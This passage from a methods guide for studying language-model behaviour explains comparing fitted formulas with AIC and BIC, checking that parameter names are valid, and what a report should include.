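Rival formulas usually differ in their number of parameters, and an extra parameter almost always improves the fit a little. Two common scores correct for this, and lower is better for both:

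AIC = 2k − 2 log L

BIC = k log n − 2 log L

Here k is the number of parameters, n the number of responses and L the probability of the data at the best fit. Suppose that adding a tendency to repeat the last choice raises log L by 3 on 1,000 choices. AIC falls by 4, which favours the longer formula, but BIC rises by 0.9, which favours the shorter one. When the scores disagree like this, the data don't settle which formula is better.

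Simulation can also show how much to trust such a comparison. Suppose the shorter formula wins in 92 of 100 simulated datasets without repetition, but also in 45 of 100 with it. A win on the real data would then favour "no repetition" by only about two to one.

Even a formula that passes all these tests may have misleading names for its parameters. Suppose the kinder remarks about a cake were also vaguer. A model that preferred vague language would then get a high weight on "kindness", and the fit would predict its choices just as well. Adding remarks that are both kind and precise would separate the two preferences. More generally, each parameter's name needs support from an experiment that should change that parameter and leave the others alone.

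Models with known training are useful because the analyst knows which parameter should change. The copies that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned are one example, and the artificial text with equal known priors is another. The easiest test of this kind requires no training. The analyst runs the same model through the whole procedure twice, as if it were two models, and should find a training-time contribution of zero, within sampling error.

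### What to report

A reader can check a split if the report of it includes:

1. The exact model versions, the dates of the runs, and every known difference between the models. If the developer hasn't disclosed the training data or the starting model, the report should say so.
2. The full prompt, including the system prompt and chat template, with the temperature, the reasoning setting and the average number of tokens written. For a commercial service, hidden instructions and steering remain possible.
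3. The score in every cell with its uncertainty, the interaction, the scale, and any cell that is missing.
4. The share of unreadable, unfinished and refused responses in each cell, and how the scoring treats them.
5. The marker's error rates in each cell, from a sample marked by hand.
6. Any overlap found between training data and test questions, and the result in a second answer format or after equal fine-tuning.
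7. For a fitted formula, the parameters fixed by convention, any estimates at their limits, the recovery results, the rival formulas and the conditions held out.
8. The experiment that supports each parameter's name. Without one, a neutral label such as "effect of the prompt on log-odds" is safer than "belief" or "preference".
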